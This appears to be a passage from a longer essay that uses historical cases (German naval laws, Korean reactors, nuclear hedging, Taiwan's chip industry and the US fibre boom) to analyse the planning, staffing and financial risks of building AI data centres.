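When Alfred von Tirpitz took over the Imperial Naval Office in 1897, Germany's parliament, the Reichstag, decided each year how many ships to pay for. Shipyards and makers of guns and armour could not count on future orders, so they were reluctant to invest in plant that had no other use. Tirpitz's Navy Law of 1898 fixed the size of the fleet, a deadline for completing it and the age at which each ship would be replaced. The Reichstag still voted on the yearly budget, but it could no longer refuse a scheduled ship without breaking its own law.

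A second law in 1900 doubled the planned number of battleships to 38. The rules on replacement also kept the shipyards busy once the fleet was complete:

large ships ordered per year = size of the fleet ÷ service life

The 1900 law provided for 38 battleships, to be replaced every 25 years, and 14 large cruisers, to be replaced every 20, which works out at about 2.2 new ships a year. Tirpitz wanted a permanent rate of three, according to the historian Ivo Lambi. He got close by adding six large cruisers in 1906 and cutting the life of battleships to 20 years in 1908, which raised the long-run rate to 2.9. The 1908 law also set a rate of four ships a year until 1911.

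Tirpitz's fleet could be smaller than Britain's, as long as it was strong enough that Britain would risk its command of the sea by fighting it. *The “Risk Fleet”* (1900), a draft memo from his Imperial Naval Office, calculated that the German battle fleet would grow from one-third to two-thirds of the strength of Britain's. The memo assumed that Britain could not expand its fleet as quickly because it had many more old ships to replace.

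The plan had a dangerous middle stage, in which the fleet would be large enough to alarm Britain but too small to deter it. Many Germans feared a surprise attack like the one on Copenhagen in 1807, when Britain seized the Danish fleet (Steinberg, *The Copenhagen Complex*, 1966). In February 1905, a member of the British naval administration said publicly that the Royal Navy could strike before the other side had read of a declaration of war. According to Lambi, Tirpitz noted later that month that the next five years would be the most dangerous.

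Britain did not attack, but it changed the kind of battleship Germany had to match. HMS *Dreadnought*, completed in 1906, carried ten heavy guns and was faster than earlier battleships, and it made them all much less valuable. Britain's large lead in older ships counted for less, but Germany had to redesign its battleships and began no new ones for about two years. Tirpitz still wanted more time at the end of 1912, when he told the Kaiser that he would like any war postponed by a year and a half.

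Britain also built faster than the memo had assumed. In 1914 it had 45 dreadnoughts in service or under construction and Germany had 26, according to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015). Germany therefore had 58% as many as Britain, short of the planned two-thirds. Because of the law, German suppliers had been confident enough to invest, but Britain had also known years in advance how many ships it had to beat.

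An AI developer that publishes a schedule covering several years makes the same trade-off. Its suppliers can expand to provide more of what it needs, but its rivals learn what they have to match. Tirpitz was in a worse position in one respect, because his ships were useful only against a rival, whereas a data centre that fails to deter anyone can still serve customers.

### The scare of 1909

A published schedule also makes any departure from it look suspicious. In October 1908 a Berlin newspaper reported that Germany had already assigned two battleship orders that were not due until April 1909. Over the winter, the British naval attaché, Captain Herbert Heath, reported that shipyards were collecting materials for them. Trevor Dawson, a director of the arms company Vickers, walked out on the ice in front of the Schichau yard in Danzig and saw work under way on the keel of a large battleship.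 He also reported that Krupp, which made Germany's heavy guns and most of its armour, was buying 1,020 tons of nickel for the second half of 1909, about as much as all the main British arms firms used in a year.

The Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, concluded that Germany was secretly speeding up its shipbuilding. It had expected Germany to have 13 dreadnoughts by spring 1912, but now feared it would have 17 or even 21, against Britain's 18. Crowds demanded eight new ships with the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait". The government had ordered only two in the previous year's programme, but eventually agreed to all eight.

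Critics at the time called the evidence gossip from arms contractors, and some historians have suspected the Admiralty of inventing the threat to get more money. The evidence was largely accurate, as Seligmann found in *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* (2010), but the Admiralty drew the wrong conclusion from it:

| | What the Admiralty believed | What was later found |
|---|---|---|
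| Contracts | Germany had placed two orders early | True: Tirpitz admitted in March 1909 that he had promised both contracts the previous autumn |
| Work | At least one yard had begun early | True: Tirpitz said Schichau wanted to keep its workers |
| Purpose | To overtake Britain in secret | To get a better price, according to Tirpitz |
| Building time | Little more than two years | 36 to 40 months |
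| German dreadnoughts in spring 1912 | 17, possibly 21 | 10 |

Most of the feared gain came from the mistake about building time. A ship due to start in April 1909 and take 36 months would have been ready 17 months early if it had instead started in November 1908 and taken 24. Starting in November without building any faster would have saved only five months. The two ships, the *Oldenburg* and the *Goeben*, actually entered service 37 and 39 months after April 1909, so the early start saved no time.

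The Admiralty focused on the wrong bottleneck in German battleship building. Heavy guns and their mountings usually took longer to make than hulls, so when Krupp expanded its gun shops, the head of naval intelligence concluded that Germany could double its output of battleships. But armour plate was also scarce. Krupp and one partner made nearly all of it, often delivered it late, and were under little pressure to improve. Design changes and failed inspections added to the delays. Seligmann found little sign in the surviving intelligence papers that the Admiralty knew of these problems.

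The Admiralty did have a more innocent explanation for the early orders. Heath's predecessor, Philip Dumas, claimed in later diary entries, letters and memoirs that he had told it in August 1908 that the Germans were bringing ships forward to give their yards work during a slump. Admiral Fisher, the head of the navy, mentioned the same reason in a letter he wrote that August.

The Admiralty also had some reason to doubt its informants. When the manager of a British gun factory reported on Krupp, it asked for confirmation because he would profit from British orders. Vickers would profit too, though the Admiralty trusted Dawson, a former naval officer. Tirpitz's admission supports what Dawson saw at Danzig, but it doesn't show whether Krupp bought the nickel for extra ships or for ships the law already provided for.

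Preparing for the worst was defensible, since Britain depended on its navy and could not inspect German yards freely. According to the historian Woodward, the British government also questioned the German ambassador directly. But Tirpitz had previously denied ordering ships early, so the Admiralty did not believe him when he said the ships would not be finished early, and Fisher wrote, "We must have a large margin against lying!"

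Analysts of data centres can make a similar mistake when they see turbines or chillers arrive ahead of schedule. The builder may have ordered early to get a better price or an earlier place in the queue, and the site still can't open until its slowest part is ready. A developer that buys early for innocent reasons could reassure its rivals by letting them check delivery dates, which they could not do with Tirpitz's promises.

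### Korean reactors, from turnkey to domestic design

South Korea had a small atomic research institute and a research reactor in the 1960s, but nobody there had built a nuclear power station. It began by buying turnkey plants, which means that one supplier designs and builds the whole plant and hands it over ready to run. The country then took over more of the work with each group of reactors:

| Stage | Reactors and first year of commercial operation | Foreign companies | Korean work and training |
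|---|---|---|---|
| Turnkey | Kori 1 (1978), Wolsong 1 and Kori 2 (1983) | Designed and delivered the whole plant | Operators trained with the suppliers; local firms did basic construction |
| Separate contracts | Six units (1985–89) | Supplied the reactors and led the engineering | The state utility managed the projects; local engineers and manufacturers worked under foreign firms |
| Joint design | Yonggwang 3 and 4 (1995–96) | Shared their design methods as subcontractors | Korean companies led; their engineers helped design the reactors at the supplier's offices in the US |
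| Standard Korean design | Ulchin 3 and 4 (1998–99) | Gave advice and supplied some parts | Korean engineers adapted the shared design and used it for later plants |

Each stage trained people for the next. Operators of the turnkey plants learned what a working reactor needs, and managers who had coordinated several foreign suppliers could later direct them. South Korea also asked for a full transfer of design methods at a good time. In the mid-1980s, few Western utilities were ordering reactors, and the American company Combustion Engineering was willing to teach a customer that might become a competitor.

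Korea took 20 years to go from its first turnkey plant to the first standard Korean one. It had electricity from the first plant throughout, so it didn't have to choose between training staff and getting capacity. A state that invites foreign companies to run its first AI data centres could also train its staff while it uses the capacity, if its contracts reserve real engineering and operating work for its own people. Otherwise it will still need the foreign operators when it builds more sites.

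But reactor design changed slowly, so what a Korean engineer learned in 1987 was still useful ten years later. AI chips and the software that connects them change every year or two. If a state takes 20 years to learn one generation of AI hardware, that hardware will be out of use by the time it finishes, so its staff would have to keep working on new clusters while they train.

### Milestones for countries new to nuclear power

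South Korea worked out this sequence largely for itself. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body for nuclear cooperation and safeguards, now offers newcomers a standard one. The IAEA's *Milestones Approach* divides a first nuclear programme into three phases, each of which ends with a test of whether the state should go on:

1. The state studies what nuclear power would require, until it is ready to make an informed commitment.
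2. It prepares laws, a regulator, a site and finance, until it is ready to invite bids or negotiate a contract.
3. It builds the plant, until it is ready to operate it.

A state new to nuclear power has to work on 19 issues in every phase of its programme. Nuclear News' *Milestones guide newcomer countries on road to nuclear power* (2014) lists these issues, including funding, the electrical grid, the regulatory framework and human resources development. Staffing therefore can't wait until construction. In the first phase, the state might estimate how many people it needs. It might then train regulators and contract negotiators in the second phase and prepare operators in the third.

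This combines the two kinds of build-up. Within each phase the state works on all 19 issues in parallel, but it commits to the programme in stages. The early phases cost far less than a reactor, so a state that isn't ready can find out before spending much. The approach also has some value for countries that already run reactors. The IAEA's *Navigating Nuclear Development* advises them to recheck their grids, supply chains and staff before building more.

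The United Arab Emirates' nuclear programme shows why staff readiness should be assessed separately from construction. The country ordered four reactors from South Korea in 2009 and planned to start the first in 2017. Builders had largely finished that unit by 2018, but it did not supply the grid until 2020, partly because the operating company needed more time to prepare its staff and satisfy the regulator. Construction problems also contributed to the delay.

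The full process takes 10 to 15 years, according to the IAEA. That would be far too slow for AI data centres, where the first building at Abilene took 16 months and chips lose much of their value in a few years. Understaffing a data centre also wastes money rather than endangering a region, as it can at a reactor. An AI builder could borrow a smaller version of the process, ordering chips for the next hall only after showing that it can staff the present one.

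### Acquiring the parts and deferring the decision

A civilian nuclear programme also gives a state some of what it needs for a bomb. In *Seeking the Bomb* (2022), the political scientist Vipin Narang describes states that develop the ability to make nuclear weapons but put off the decision to build them as hedgers. He distinguishes them from states that have decided to build a bomb and are racing openly, working under a powerful ally's protection, or hiding the project.

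According to Narang, states hedge for different reasons. Some acquire nuclear technology with little thought of weapons but keep the option of building them. Japan and West Germany kept that option partly as insurance in case the US stopped protecting them, which also gave the US a reason to keep its promises. Sweden went much further towards a weapon while its politicians disagreed about whether to build one, but eventually gave up the option.

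In the terms used earlier, a hedger invests in option value by shortening the time from decision to weapon without taking on the full burden of becoming a nuclear power. But suppliers can limit how far a hedger goes. South Korea agreed in 1975 to buy a French plant that could have extracted plutonium from used reactor fuel, then cancelled the deal in 1976 after the US threatened to withhold cooperation on civilian reactors.

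Hedging can also fail to reassure rivals. Narang had classed Iran as a hedger. US intelligence said in March 2025 that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, but Israel and the US bombed its nuclear sites that June. A rival that fears a hedger could build a bomb quickly may prefer to strike before the hedger decides whether to build one. This risk is similar to Tirpitz's danger period.

A state can hedge in AI by preparing powered data halls without buying the chips. At Epoch AI's rates, this costs about $12 billion per gigawatt, but the state would still need a supplier willing to sell it chips at short notice. If it buys the chips as well, it must keep replacing them, whereas plutonium keeps for decades. By the formula used for the German fleet, a state whose chips last five years must replace a fifth of them each year, which costs about $5.2 billion per gigawatt at constant prices.

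The chips can earn back their cost by serving customers until a state needs them, and it could redirect them to a military or national project within days if it controls the software and the sites. An AI hedge may therefore cost a state almost nothing during a shortage. This commercial use also makes the hedge hard for rivals to identify, because every country with a large cloud industry has one, whether it intended to or not.

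### Taiwan trains engineers before it builds factories

Taiwan's chip industry began with a project that cost about $10 million, or roughly $60 million in today's money. That would buy about 1.5 MW of data centre capacity, going by Epoch's figures. Officials took advice from engineers of Chinese origin who worked in the US, and in 1976 a government research institute, ITRI, signed a licensing agreement with the American electronics company RCA.

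Taiwan wanted RCA's method of making chips, though it was several years behind the best, because RCA was willing to teach the whole process, from design to testing and factory management. ITRI sent about 40 engineers to RCA's sites in the US, where each learned a particular part of the work. They then returned to run a pilot plant, which opened in 1977 and made simple chips for products such as digital watches. According to ITRI's own accounts, the plant was soon producing a higher share of working chips than RCA's factory.

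The pilot plant let Taiwan test whether its engineers could make chips before anyone paid for a large factory. In 1980 ITRI helped set up a commercial company, United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), with staff and methods from the project. A later, more advanced pilot plant became the starting point for Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) in 1987. The state provided about half of TSMC's capital, and the Dutch company Philips provided more than a quarter, along with technology.

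TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, had spent 25 years at Texas Instruments. He decided that TSMC would make chips for other companies and design none of its own. This suited Taiwan, which had become good at manufacturing but had few well-known products. TSMC could also fill its factories with orders from many chip designers, who did not have to fear that it would compete with them.

Training staff before expanding production worked here partly because skills stayed useful for longer than equipment. The first pilot plant was soon out of date, but engineers who had learned to find faults in one production process could use that knowledge on the next. Several people who trained at RCA went on to lead Taiwanese chip companies. But the approach was slow. TSMC was founded eleven years after the RCA licence and took about three more decades to overtake the leading American manufacturer.

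Samsung took a more expensive route in South Korea. In 1983 it announced that it would mass-produce memory chips, bought a design from the American company Micron, recruited Korean engineers who had worked in the US, and built its factory at the same time. It had a working product within a year, then lost money for several years until memory prices recovered. It survived because its other businesses covered the losses. A builder with rich backers and experienced recruits can hire staff and build at scale at the same time, while one with neither has more reason to copy Taiwan.

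Neither case proves that the order caused the success, because countries that trained engineers but never produced a company like TSMC get much less attention. Taiwan also had hundreds of engineers abroad whom it could persuade to return, and an American company willing to teach them.

States that want AI capability today may not find a teacher like RCA. They can train people on openly published models and small public clusters, as the EU's AI factories do, but the leading developers keep their best methods secret. Second-best work also has a smaller market. An old process could make a good watch chip in 1977, whereas AI customers can usually reach a better model over the internet. The state may have to pay for its pilot cluster as training and expect little revenue from it.

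### The fibre overbuild

Taiwan tested whether it could make chips before it expanded production. The companies that built US fibre networks already knew how to lay cable, but they overestimated how much of it people would use.

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened US phone and data markets to more competition as the internet was spreading. A claim soon circulated that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. It came largely from people at WorldCom, a telecoms company that ran one of the biggest internet networks, and it appeared in a US government report in 1998. Traffic may have grown that fast briefly in 1995 and 1996, but Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko of AT&T examined the available figures in 1998 and found that it was roughly doubling each year.

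Over four years, traffic that doubles every year grows 16-fold, while traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 25,000-fold. A network built for the faster rate would be far too large if traffic only doubled every year. WorldCom's rivals could not see its traffic, and a company that doubted the 100-day figure risked having too little capacity if it was true.

By a common estimate, telecoms companies invested more than $500 billion, much of it borrowed, in fibre, switches and wireless networks in the five years after the Act. Several laid cable along the same routes. Engineers also learned to send many colours of light through a single strand, each carrying its own data, which increased the capacity of cable already in the ground. Soon after the boom, only 2.7% of fibre was in use, according to one widely quoted estimate.

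That figure exaggerates the waste. Digging the trench is usually the expensive part and extra strands add little to the cost, so a sensible builder would always lay more than it needed at first. The companies got into trouble because too many of them had dug trenches and prices fell faster than their debts. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network, went bankrupt in January 2002, and WorldCom followed in July, after admitting to a huge accounting fraud. Global Crossing had listed assets of more than $22 billion, but investors later bought 61.5% of it for $250 million, which valued the whole company at about $400 million.

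Equipment makers lost money too. Companies such as Lucent had lent their customers money to buy equipment, and when the customers failed, Lucent lost both the loans and the sales. Broadcom's position with Anthropic, described earlier, has the same weakness.

### How long spare capacity keeps its value

The fibre itself survived its owners. Cable can last 25 years or more, so the new owners could wait for demand and upgrade only the electronics at each end. If 2.7% of a network is in use and traffic doubles every year, it fills up after:

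log₂(1 ÷ 0.027) ≈ 5.2 years

In practice it took longer, because the capacity of each strand kept rising. But a cable left unused for five or even ten years still has most of its working life left. Video services and cloud companies later used much of this capacity, and people who had never invested in the networks benefited from cheap connections.

AI chips lose value too quickly to sit unused that long. If the trend described earlier continues, a new chip in five years will do roughly six times as much work as today's for the same power. A chip left idle until demand returns will have to compete with those newer chips. It may still earn more than its electricity costs if compute is scarce, but its owner is unlikely to recover the purchase price.

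Only the buildings, land and utility works of an AI data centre resemble fibre, because a later owner could use them for new chips. A five-year slump would therefore put about two-thirds of the investment at risk, even if someone eventually made good use of the site.

Defenders of today's spending reply that data centre capacity is now sold before it is finished. They say fibre companies built for customers they hoped to find, whereas AI developers sign contracts for data centres still under construction and use the chips as soon as they work. Developers' behaviour in late 2026 is good evidence for this. They have been renting expensive short-term capacity and looking for small sites to cover delays, which they would not do if they had many idle chips. Anthropic's revenue is also much better evidence of demand than WorldCom's claim about traffic.

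But the fibre companies had advance sales too. They sold each other long-term rights to use cables, and some swapped similar amounts of capacity and reported the exchange as revenue. To outsiders, these deals looked like demand. Many of the buyers were carriers relying on the same traffic forecasts as the sellers, so when those forecasts proved wrong, the sellers lost customers.

A signed contract therefore protects the builder only while the buyer can pay. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have large profits from other businesses, unlike most of the fibre companies' customers. OpenAI and Anthropic depend much more on continued growth, and Anthropic's customers have committed to pay it far less than it has promised to pay its suppliers. Anthropic's landlords have leased out their capacity, but Anthropic has not yet made most of the sales that will pay for the later years of rent.
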